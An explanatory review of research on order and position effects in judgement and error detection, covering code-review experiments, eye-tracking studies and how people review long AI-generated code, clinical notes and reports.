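In 2001, Richard Petty and his colleagues found that motivation to think can strengthen either primacy or recency, depending on how a text presents its arguments. The experiments on accountability and consequential mistakes, by contrast, suggest that people who care more about a question are less influenced by order.

People in their two studies read arguments for and against a proposed exam policy. Some read the arguments in two labelled groups, one for and one against, which the researchers call chunking. Others read the same arguments without labelled groups. One study varied how personally relevant the policy was to the reader, and the other compared people who enjoy thinking with people who don't.

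| Format of the arguments | Readers more motivated to think | Readers less motivated to think |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled groups | More primacy | Less primacy |
| No labelled groups | More recency | Less recency |

One possible explanation is that a labelled group gives motivated readers a clear point at which to form an opinion. After thinking hard about the first group, they may argue against the second or interpret it in light of that opinion. Without labels, they have no obvious place to stop and decide, so they keep revising their opinion until the last argument. The studies varied the format and measured the resulting judgements, but those results alone don't establish that readers reasoned this way.

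The type of motivation could explain why these results differ from Kruglanski's. Someone who fears being wrong has a reason to keep the question open, while someone who finds the subject interesting may form a firm opinion early and then defend it with more skill. For a reviewer, headings such as "Strengths" and "Weaknesses" might therefore increase the influence of whichever section comes first, even though they make the report easier to follow.

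### Why there is no general rule

Whether early or late evidence gets more weight can change even when the evidence stays the same. Hendrick and Costantini's students gave more weight to early numbers, while Anderson's gave more weight to late ones, and a major difference was how often they had to answer. But how often people are asked doesn't fully determine how they think. *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series* (Schlottmann, 2018) describes research showing that adults often update their opinions spontaneously, even when asked for one only at the end. A reviewer who gives a single verdict after reading a long document may therefore have been revising it throughout.

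Schlottmann tested 80 children, most of them about six or nine years old. In one task, the children turned over four cards that showed whether a child in a story had been nice or naughty, and judged how good that child had been all year. The latest card strongly influenced their judgements when they gave one after each card, but this recency effect disappeared when they saw the same sequences and judged only at the end.

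The effect of the latest card was also short-lived. The children built up a more stable underlying opinion that reflected all the cards, and Schlottmann cites similar findings for adults. Much of the recency that experiments measure might therefore fade if people got more evidence or gave their opinion later. Baird and Zelin, like Qiao and Lagnado, asked for judgements straight after the last evidence, so their results can't show whether the order would still matter the next day.

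When people update their opinion as they read, that opinion often has little to do with what they can recall afterwards, so recall doesn't reliably show which evidence influenced them. A reviewer may forget the details of page 5 but keep the good opinion they formed there, and may vividly remember a detail from page 40 that didn't affect their opinion.

The belief-adjustment model identifies some of the conditions that influence order effects but doesn't reliably predict how they combine. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis for research on intelligence analysts, concludes that its results undermine key assumptions of the model. It finds that order effects probably depend on the amount and type of information, on whether people have to rely on memory, and on whether they are accountable for their judgement. It finds no compelling evidence that order effects differ between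 intelligence work and other work.

Most of these experiments separate all the good evidence from all the bad, but a reviewer is more likely to meet one damaging fact in an otherwise favourable report. *Valence and position of inconsistent information in impression formation* (1981) tested a similar case by inserting one contradictory statement at the beginning, middle or end of a description of a person. Students rated the person's character immediately and again a week later. The position of the statement made no significant difference, although there was a consistent trend towards primacy. Negative information influenced the students more than positive information in four of the six final ratings. Once a reader has noticed a serious problem, its content may therefore matter more than its position.

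## Where errors are missed when people check long material

A serious mistake can affect a reviewer's verdict only if the reviewer notices it. People read differently when they are looking for mistakes than when they are studying a text or forming an opinion of it, so the parts where they miss errors may not be the parts they remember least or give the least weight.

### Spell-checking a single page

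Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, tracked the eye movements of 60 Swedish speakers reading eight texts of 146 words, each on a single screen. Depending on the text, they asked people to read normally, read thoroughly, skim or look for spelling errors. People answered five multiple-choice questions after each text and had no time limit.

People took about 29% longer to spell-check a text than to read it normally, but they got an average of 0.7 fewer of the five questions right. Skimming lowered the score by about the same amount and took less than half as long as spell-checking. People can evidently examine the words on a page more slowly and still understand less of the text.

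During normal reading, people spent less time on words further down the page. In Strukelj and Niehorster's statistical model, the time per character fell by about 13% between the second line and the second-to-last. People checking spelling showed no such drop. In an analysis of whole lines instead of single words, their reading time rose by about 2% per line, while normal readers' time did not change reliably. Both analyses exclude the first and last lines, where reading times differed greatly from the rest.

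People reading normally may need extra time at the start to work out what a text is about, and less once they know. Strukelj and Niehorster suggest that people checking spelling put less effort into understanding the text throughout, so their pace stays even.

People who check half a page at an even pace may not keep that up over forty pages. Skimmers in Strukelj and Niehorster's experiment also spread their time evenly, but Duggan and Payne's skimmers, who had eleven pages and a time limit, spent less time per word on the later pages. Strukelj and Niehorster also used texts with no spelling errors so that everyone would read identical words. As a result, they measured how long people spent looking for errors in each part of the page but could not measure how many they would have caught there.

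### Comments in code reviews

Researchers can use records of code reviews to study how people check longer material. Bacchelli (2022) reports from an earlier study with Baum and Schneider that in more than half of reviews, reviewers began with the first file shown. Almost 40% of their moves between files went to the next one in the list. The displayed order clearly influences reviewers, but a file's place in the list only roughly predicts when they read it.

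Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Only 26,685 had review comments after the researchers excluded comments written by bots. Files further down the list got fewer comments, with a correlation of −0.20 between position and number of comments.

The decline remained when Fregnan and colleagues adjusted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests. In their model, the odds of receiving any comment were about 29% lower for the last file in the list than for the first. Being a test file lowered the odds more, by roughly half.

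Part of the decline could come from how reviewers write comments. A reviewer who finds the same problem in five files may mention it only in the first and ask the programmer to fix the rest. Fregnan and colleagues checked 100 pull requests for such comments and found them in only eight. They also counted only the first comment in each discussion, so one long discussion of an early file could not produce the pattern. When they looked only at the code as first submitted, without the changes reviewers had requested, the correlation weakened to −0.15.

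A blogger's reanalysis of the same data, Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, estimates that each file got about 16% fewer comments than the one before it. At that rate, the fifth file would get half as many comments as the first. The estimate covers only pull requests with fewer than ten files and at least one comment. The blogger calls it a rough guide, since the model left 64% of the variation unexplained.

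### Two defects in five files

Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment with planted defects, because comment counts can't show whether reviewers missed anything in the later files. The 106 participants, 72 of whom described themselves as software developers, reviewed a code change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. They worked at their own pace and did not know about the planted defects.

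One defect was in a rule for customer discounts. Under the written description, customers at levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The other was in the shipping cost calculation. The code had no instruction to stop after working out the cost for the United Kingdom, so it also added the charge for countries not on its list.

| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file | Difference |
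|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 25 points |
| Shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 9 points |

The odds of finding the discount defect were 64% lower when it was in the last file (p = 0.011). The difference for the shipping defect was not significant (p = 0.346).

Fregnan and colleagues say in their summary that position did not affect whether people found the shipping defect, but the experiment was too small to establish that. The difference was 9 points in favour of the first file, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points in favour of the last file to 28 in favour of the first. That interval includes the 25 points found for the discount defect, so position may matter equally for both defects and the gap between 9 and 25 may be due to chance.

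The evidence for a position effect is clearer when the results for the two defects are combined. Each participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last. Of the 50 people who found exactly one defect, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position mattered more for the discount defect because it takes more effort to find. A reviewer has to read the description, understand the code and notice that they disagree. The shipping defect is a familiar pattern that a programmer can recognise without understanding the calculation. One participant who found it had forgotten the same instruction before and was used to checking for it. Another, who missed the discount defect, admitted not reading the description carefully enough.

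If this explanation is right, tired or hurried reviewers would keep catching mistakes they can recognise at a glance but start missing those they have to reason about. Spell-checking fits, since people kept an even pace at a task that requires little understanding. But the explanation remains a guess, because the experiment had only one defect of each kind and did not measure effort.

### Viewing time and reviewers' own explanations

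Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09, which is 29% less. Both groups showed this difference, whichever defect came first. These times only measure what was on screen, and two short files can be partly visible at once. But six minutes is long enough to read about 50 lines of code, so most of those who missed a defect in the last file probably hadn't just run out of time.

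Afterward, Fregnan and colleagues showed the participants both defects and asked whether position had affected their ability to find the defects. About 73% said no for the discount defect and 76% for the shipping defect. Fregnan and colleagues see a mismatch between what developers believe and what the experiment found.

But many of those participants could have been right about themselves. If moving the discount defect lowers the catch rate from 61% to 36%, the move may change the result for only about 25 of every 100 reviewers. The other 75 would find the defect in both places or in neither. Reviewers can't tell which group they are in, because each sees the defect in only one place, so their confidence that position made no difference doesn't help much in deciding whether the last pages need a second look.

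Even for the discount defect, position accounted for only about 6% of the variation in who found it. Shape of Code reports a similar result from the experiment's data. In its model, having a defect in the first file helped reviewers as much as three years of Java experience, but the model explained almost none of the overall variation. Most of the difference between reviewers who find a defect and those who miss it must come from other factors, such as skill or luck. Still, a 25-point drop is large for a team that wants to catch the defect.

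The participants may also have been more patient than typical reviewers. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, Fregnan and colleagues kept only those who completed every step, and they excluded anyone who spent less than ten minutes and left no remarks. People who lose interest halfway through a review would probably miss more in the last file, but many of them would not be in the results.

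The defects were always in the first and fifth files, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers catch fewer defects in each successive file or do worst in the middle, as people do when recalling word lists.

### Bug fixes after the review

If position affects code review in real projects, more bugs should remain in the later files. Rahman and colleagues looked for these bugs in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages. They assumed that a review had missed a defect in a file if the next pull request to change that file was a bug fix.

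By this measure, reviewers had missed a defect in 56.7% of files at position 1 and 61.5% at position 30. The increase is statistically significant, as almost any difference would be with 756,814 files, but it is very small. The average position was 8.95 for files with a later bug fix and 8.58 for the others, a difference of 0.044 standard deviations. If one file of each kind were picked at random, the one with the bug fix would be further down the list about 51% of the time.

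This measure may not capture missed defects well. Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes by searching programmers' descriptions of their changes for words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash". Two experienced developers checked 384 of these labels and agreed with at least 96% of them. Their check supports the labels, but it doesn't show that the bug was already in the file at the earlier review, or that a reviewer could have seen it. A fix may correct an older mistake, or adapt the file to a requirement that didn't exist at the time. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call their measure a proxy.

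The percentages also leave out every file that no later pull request changed, so a file that never needed another change doesn't count as a success. Judging by the sizes that Rahman and colleagues report, the pull requests contained at least 1.7 million files, and fewer than half of them entered the comparison.

Leaving out these files could reverse the comparison. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 files at each position, and programmers later change 500 of those at position 1 but only 400 of those at position 30. At the reported percentages, about 284 of the early files and 246 of the late ones would get bug fixes. A smaller share of all the late files reviewed would then have bug fixes, although the reported percentage is higher for late files.

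Because the files appear in alphabetical order, their names could also produce a difference. Rahman and colleagues note that files early in the alphabet may more often be central parts of a program, which many other parts depend on and which are more prone to defects anyway. They repeated the analysis with only program files and got similar results, but did not adjust for each file's complexity or how often it changed.

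### Position and the size of the pull request

Every pull request has a file at position 1, but only those with at least 30 files have one at position 30. Comparing the two positions therefore partly compares large pull requests with pull requests of all sizes, which could create a false position effect. For example, if half the pull requests have ten files, half have thirty, and position makes no difference within either group, a difference between the groups could still look like an effect of position.

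| Invented pull requests | Bug fixes at position 1 | Bug fixes at position 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten files | 50% | No such position |
| Thirty files | 60% | 60% |
| Both sizes together | 55% | 60% |

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare early and late files in pull requests of the same size. Rahman and colleagues set out to examine how size changes the effect of position, but they report bug fixes by position and by size separately. The position effect could also be stronger than it appears, because pull requests with only two or three files had a high rate of later bug fixes and add files only to the first three positions.

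The rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them, but they warn against treating ten files as a universal ideal. Such a deep dip at ten files could also come from a few projects that make many routine changes of that size. Comparing the projects would help to check this.

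Size had a clearer effect on comments. The odds of a file getting a comment fell by about 8.7% with each added file, in a model that didn't include the file's position. If reviewers commented on one file in a five-file pull request, then at the reported rate they would comment on about 14% of the files in a ten-file pull request, or one or two of them. The number of files without any comment would rise from four to eight or nine.

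Files that later needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received reviewer comments, after adjusting for size. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap" because the comments were not associated with fewer bugs. Reviewers probably comment more on complicated files, which are also more likely to contain bugs, so the comments may have prevented many defects and still left these files with more than average.

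In the earlier experiment, with both defects combined, participants found 60 of 106 in the first file and 42 of 106 in the last, so they were about 43% more likely to find a defect in the first file. The "64% more likely" that Rahman and colleagues quote from this experiment comes from a misread odds ratio and covers only the discount defect.

### The same mistake in short and long changes

Stronger evidence on length requires planting similar mistakes in short and long material. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) did this in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, with 50 participants, nearly all professional software developers. Each reviewed one small change to a text editor and then two large ones in random order. The researchers planted most of the defects, and three were already in the code.

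| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average number found | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Review time per line | 16 seconds | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

The reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. Some of the defects in the large changes were harder, so Baum and colleagues also compared a single kind of mistake, in which a programmer passes two values to another part of the program in the wrong order, like entering a surname in the box for a first name. The small change had one such mistake, which 38 of the 50 reviewers found (76%). Large change A had two. Of the 25 people who reviewed A as their first large change, 9 found one of the mistakes (36%) and 8 found the other (32%).

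Fatigue is unlikely to explain much of the drop from 76%, although groups of 25 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. All the reviewers saw the small change first, so they might have been more tired when they checked the large ones. But those who got change A last did no worse at finding the swapped values than those who got it second. In the last review, 10 of 25 reviewers found one of the mistakes and 8 of 25 found the other.

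Time per line is a more obvious explanation. The large changes had roughly 8 to 16 times as many lines as the small one, but the reviewers spent only about three times as long on them. They had no time limit, so they chose this pace. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded the reviewers or the reviewers chose to put in less effort. If overload were the cause, people with less working memory should have suffered more from the extra length, but there was no reliable sign of this in the experiment.

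Reviewing time also explains much of the drop in defects found over the session. People spent an average of 30.0 minutes on the first large review and 20.7 on the second, and the number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Time fell by almost a third and defects found by about a fifth, so people were not finding fewer defects per minute. Across the whole experiment, each extra 15 minutes of reviewing was associated with about one more defect found. The extra time may not have caused this, because more careful people may both take longer and find more.

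Of the 92 people who completed the small review, 24 dropped out during the first large review and 13 during the second. Those who dropped out had also done less well on the small review, so the group would probably have found fewer of the defects in the large changes if they had stayed.

### Defects spread over several places

Some mistakes are visible only when a reader compares different parts of the text. If a programmer swaps two values, the line looks normal, and a reviewer can recognise the mistake only by comparing it with the part of the program that receives the values. Researchers call this a delocalized defect, one that people can find only, or much more easily, by combining information from several parts of the code. The forty-page report has the same kind of mistake if it describes a survey of 1,200 households on page 5 and gives the number as 1,500 on page 35.

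Finding a delocalized defect, one that isn't visible in any one place, should depend on working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Baum and colleagues measured this capacity in 45 of their reviewers by having them remember sequences of letters while doing arithmetic. Reviewers with better scores tended to find more of the delocalized defects (a correlation of 0.24), but scores had almost no correlation with finding defects visible in one place (−0.01).

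A correlation of 0.24 is modest, and it is based on only six delocalized defects across the three changes. Nearly everyone who found many of them had a high memory score, but many people with high scores found few. Baum and colleagues conclude that good working memory improves a reviewer's chances without guaranteeing success. The number of delocalized defects found was more strongly related to time spent on the reviews than to memory.

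Baum and colleagues classed each defect only as delocalized or not, so their results don't show whether the distance between a defect's parts matters. That distance varied with the defect and with the order in which they showed the code. It could matter a great deal, since a reviewer can look back and forth between two lines on the same screen, but not between two lines 30 pages apart. Baum and colleagues also tested whether showing related parts of the code close together helped, but their results were inconclusive. A delocalized defect also has two positions, and a reviewer who is inattentive at either can miss it.

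Skimming the whole document first may help reviewers find errors. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and colleagues in which some reviewers scanned all of the code before examining individual lines. Those who spent too little time on this scan took longer to find defects. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic repeated the experiment in 2012 and also found that people who scanned for longer found the defect sooner. These results concern speed rather than missed errors, and the better programmers may have been the ones who scanned first. Still, if a figure on page 5, such as the number of households, matters again on page 35, a reviewer who has already glanced at page 35 has a better chance of noticing its importance.

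### From code to prose

None of these experiments tested readers on the same error placed early and late in a long prose document. Strukelj and Niehorster used prose without errors, and Fregnan and Baum seeded errors only in code. Their results suggest what may happen in a forty-page report, but we can't use them to calculate how often readers would catch an error near the end.

People probably read prose more sequentially than code. Fregnan and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Busjahn and others in which people jumped around more within code than within ordinary text. Reviewers also jump between files, and in an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 42.4% of developers said they followed the default alphabetical order. A reviewer who opens the last file first will be fresh for it, which weakens any effect of its position in the list. The position effect could be stronger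 in a report that most people read from page 1, because they reach the late pages after reading the rest.

Prose often repeats its main points. A wrong total on page 38 may also appear in the summary on page 1, which gives the reviewer two chances to notice it, whereas a programmer's mistake in the fifth file may appear nowhere else.

The kind of error probably matters in prose as well. A misspelled name may be nearly as easy to catch on page 38 as on page 2, because the reviewer only needs to look at the word. A conclusion on page 38 that goes beyond the data on page 20 would be much easier to miss at the end of a long session, because the reviewer has to understand both pages to notice the problem. An experiment could test this by planting both kinds of error near the beginning, middle and end of the same report.

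## What is known about people reviewing long AI-generated outputs

Nearly all the experiments so far used text or code that people had written. Reviewers now also check clinical notes, legal filings, reports and code that AI systems can draft faster than anyone can read. Researchers have measured how much human review this material gets, how many errors people catch in it and, in a few cases, how far they read. None of the studies below moved the same error from an early page to a late one in a long AI draft, so they provide only indirect evidence about position effects.

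### Twice as much code to review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI coding tools to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

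More people were also submitting code, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
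| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so the amount of reviewing rose even though the share with a written human comment fell. If the percentages apply to the same months as the totals, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, the number without one quadrupled, and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

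The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had time for only a few thorough reviews and dealt with the extra work by approving more code without comment, although someone who approves code silently may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

It is harder to tell whether more errors got through. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository over the next one or two weeks. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but acknowledge that reverts miss many defects. Programmers can fix a mistake without undoing the whole change, and some mistakes go unnoticed. The automated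 reviewers may also have caught some of what people missed.

The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, though He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat. The unmerged share may have risen from 9% to 15% because reviewers rejected more bad code, or because developers abandoned more of what they had produced with little effort.

Reviewers did not seem to think AI-written code needed less scrutiny. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 request, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The drop in human review therefore probably came from the volume of code and the company's move to automated review, although the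 labels were not assigned at random and the labelled code may differ in other ways.

The study did not record where in a pull request the reviewers commented. In earlier research, files later in a pull request got fewer comments, and people spent less time per line on long changes. If those patterns hold here, longer pull requests would leave more late material with little review. The company had many new repositories and no limit on AI tool spending, so its increase in volume was probably larger than at most companies.

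### AI-written code in open-source projects

Studies of open-source software also find gaps in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) without signs of AI use got at least one formal review from someone other than the author. The rate was typically lower for those with signs of AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

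The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. If one person submits 100 pull requests and gets 50 reviewed, while ten others each submit ten and get eight reviewed, the review rate is 65% across all pull requests but 77% for the average contributor. A few prolific people may therefore account for much of the unreviewed AI-written code. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators" in the paper, apparently people who run many AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI use was detectable in the paper's data, so they were already getting less review than others.

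*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people made with AI help received no explicit review before they were closed. Developers with little ownership of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern reversed for changes written without AI. Newcomers may have used AI for simple tasks that needed little checking, and the paper calls for research on which tasks they take on.

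When people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code, but He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds. Neither result suggests that reviewers are careless with the AI code they examine. The larger gap is in how much code they examine at all, and if nobody opens a pull request, its errors go undetected regardless of which file they are in.

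### Catch rates in AI drafts

In a simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before "sending" the replies.

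Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the physicians' catch rate at about a quarter to a third in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, which is about what a catch rate of one third would produce. A physician with a one-in-three chance of catching each of the four errors would catch all four only once in 81 attempts.

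The physicians missed these errors even though replies to patients are short. They might have become less careful over the 18 messages, but the published catch rate combines early and late messages. Every draft came from AI, so the experiment also can't show whether the physicians would have caught more errors in a colleague's drafts.

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 75 reviews of medical summaries from three clinicians who had the source text. Without automated flags, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, a larger share of errors than Biro's physicians found. Having the source probably helped, but this comparison can't establish that. The two studies used different documents and errors, and three clinicians are too few to represent the profession.

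Fox and colleagues report that, in published studies, people caught from about 25% to 92% of errors in clinical text, depending on the task and on whether they had the source. This range is too wide for any single figure to serve as the normal catch rate for AI drafts.

Reviewers whose only task is to mark errors can do well. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists annotated radiology reports that had errors planted in them. Two of the four read each report, without knowing how many errors it contained.

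| Errors planted in the report | Average number of errors each reader marked |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

If the reports were spread evenly within each range, readers marked about 87 errors for every 100 planted in reports with one or two errors, and about 70 for every 100 in reports with five to seven. A reader could miss a planted error and mark something else, so these figures are not catch rates. But the radiologists marked very little in the error-free reports, so most of their marks were probably for planted errors.

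The physicians in Biro's study were answering patients, which may explain part of the difference. A physician who wants to send a good reply has less reason to check every statement in the draft than a radiologist assigned to find mistakes.

Disagreement about which errors matter further complicates the comparison. All the errors planted in *RadMatch* were meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they marked to be insignificant. A physician may likewise notice a questionable sentence in a draft and leave it because it seems harmless, and a study that looks only at the edited text would count this as a missed error.

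### Errors that leave no trace in the text

An error of commission is something wrong in the text, such as an invented court case or a misquoted source. An error of omission is something missing that should be there. In *From Process to Evidence* (2026), James Bryan Williams explains why this distinction matters to lawyers, whom courts increasingly require to review AI-assisted filings. A lawyer can look up every case that a filing cites, but if the filing leaves out a decision that the court has to follow, nothing in it will point the lawyer to that decision. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do.

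AI-generated clinical notes contain both invented details and omissions. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes, products that turn a recorded consultation into a note. Two of them described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations, which any doctor can see is wrong. But a note that leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned may read perfectly well. In three published audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in such notes.

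Williams's argument is too strong for experts who know what a document should contain. Without redoing all the work, a doctor may notice that a discharge summary has no follow-up plan, and a specialist lawyer may notice that a famous case is missing. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors. But expertise helps only with information that a reader would expect to see. For example, a doctor can't infer from medical knowledge alone that a particular patient is allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic, if the note doesn't mention it.

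The doctor who held the consultation may also remember the patient mentioning the allergy. That memory would be less reliable if the doctor reviews the day's notes in the evening, when they have to tell many similar conversations apart. By the ratio rule for recency, the morning's patients would no longer stand out from one another. A colleague who reviews the note did not hear the conversation and needs the recording or transcript.

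Comparing a document with its source takes far more reading than reviewing the document alone. One of the collections Bedi and colleagues used consists of hospital discharge summaries. The records behind each summary averaged about 359 sentences, and the AI-generated summary was a tenth as long. A reviewer who reads both must therefore read nearly 400 sentences instead of about 36. Checking even a short summary for omissions can thus bring the same problems of time and attention as reviewing a long document.

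When a summary omits something, the omitted information has a position in the source but not in the draft. A reviewer who reads 359 sentences of records may be less attentive by the end and so fail to notice that the summary leaves out something from the last ten. The experiments on reading time and mind-wandering make this likely, but they did not test it.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an omission. Fox and colleagues note that a concise clinical note can legitimately leave things out. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently judged 250 possible omissions that a program had identified in 25 AI-generated hospital summaries. At least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but both did for only 71. Both rejected the other 109, so they agreed on 72% of the 250.

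A reviewer's catch rate for omissions depends on who decides what is missing. An answer key listing everything that either clinician wanted would have 141 items. A key listing only what both wanted would have half as many, and a reviewer could score much higher on it without reading any better.

### How far people read

A few studies have recorded how much of an AI-assisted text people open or read. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) showed 251 judges pairs of short opinion pieces on remote work and asked which piece in each pair a human had written. All the writers had access to an AI chatbot, and most had pasted in its text almost word for word. The judges saw the first 150 words of each piece and could expand either one to read the rest. In 76.3% of their 1,999 responses, they expanded neither.

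The pieces averaged about 275 words, so in three-quarters of the responses the judges chose after seeing only a little over half of each text. They may not have read the previews either. Reading both previews at 225 words a minute would take 80 seconds, but a quarter of the responses took less than 10.6 seconds, barely longer than the 10-second wait the software imposed.

Most of the judges didn't read far enough to find a mistake in the last paragraph, but they weren't looking for mistakes and had little reason to continue once a piece seemed human or artificial. Many came through advertisements on Reddit and had nothing at stake. The study shows how readily people judge a text by its opening when the rest takes an extra click, but its 76.3% figure is a poor estimate of how many professional reviewers stop early.

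Tabach also looked for fatigue by dividing each judge's responses into an early, a middle and a late third. The judges' overall preference between groups of writers barely changed. They chose one group's pieces 45.87% of the time in the early third, 45.74% in the middle third and 46.03% in the late third. Tabach concludes that there was no clear fatigue effect.

This test was very unlikely to detect a fatigue effect. The judges' overall preference was only about four points from an even split, so even if they had been guessing by the end, the figure for the last third would have risen only to around 50%. With about 670 responses in each third, chance alone could produce a difference of about five points between one third and another. The sessions were also short, averaging eight pairs per judge. Judges who got tired could leave, and only 76 of the 315 people who started went through all the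 pairs.

In the Asta logs, users opened the later sections of AI-written reports less often than earlier ones. This evidence is closer to how people read long documents, but neither study tracked readers' eye movements.

AI can also give people more to read before anyone decides that the text is needed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals in New York, found that they used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got an answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI drafts are generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and found inconsistent evidence that the drafts save time.

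### Whether fluent writing hides weak passages

AI text might be harder to review than human text because it reads equally well throughout, which would give a reviewer fewer signs of where to look. In a colleague's report, a vague paragraph or a clumsy transition may show where the writer was unsure or in a hurry, and a reviewer can slow down there. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* notes that AI writing tools produce fluent text whether or not it is correct.

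This explanation is plausible but untested. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, discusses the closely related idea that fluent and confident wording increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. None of the studies it identified had tested that idea directly.

People can defer to a machine too much. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the review describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

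| Experience of the radiologists | Usual share of correct ratings | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestion was only a category on a rating scale, so automation bias evidently can occur without fluent prose. The experiment doesn't show whether fluent prose would make it worse. The radiologists also saw far more wrong suggestions than they might in practice, and they had just seen ten correct ones in a row.

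Doctors' own accounts can't isolate the effect of fluency either. In interviews for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most physicians described their approach as "trust but verify", but some admitted they probably trusted the tool more than they should. One assumed that it accurately recorded consultations in languages the physician didn't speak, and so couldn't have checked those notes against the conversations, however well or badly the notes were written.

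If fluency does remove useful cues, position could matter more in AI text. A reviewer who finds no reason to slow down on page 38 may hurry through it as usual. To test this, researchers could plant the same errors in an evenly polished report and in one with some rough passages, and vary where the errors appear. The rough passages would have to include correct statements as well as errors, because human writers also make mistakes in well-written passages.

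### Whether an opening summary steers the reader

Long AI reports often begin with a summary by the same system that wrote the rest. The summary might affect a review by directing attention to some sections rather than others, or by giving the reader an opinion before they have seen the evidence.

Evidence for both effects comes from other settings. An abstract changed what the students in Meschino's study read next, and people under time pressure gave more weight to early information about a person. The radiologists in Dratsch's study often accepted a wrong conclusion even though they could judge the image themselves. A wrong summary on page 1 would therefore plausibly make a reviewer less likely to question page 38.

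However, some of Asta's users skipped the introduction and came back to it later. These readers would use a summary to check what they had already read, and it could influence them quite differently from readers who start with it.

When the same AI system writes a report and its summary, the summary can repeat the report's errors. If page 38 contains a wrong total and page 1 repeats it, a reviewer who compares the two pages will find nothing wrong. A person summarising someone else's report might notice the mistake or copy the number from a better source, but human authors summarising their own reports can repeat their errors too. The studies described here did not test whether AI summaries do this more often, or whether reviewers catch fewer errors as a result.

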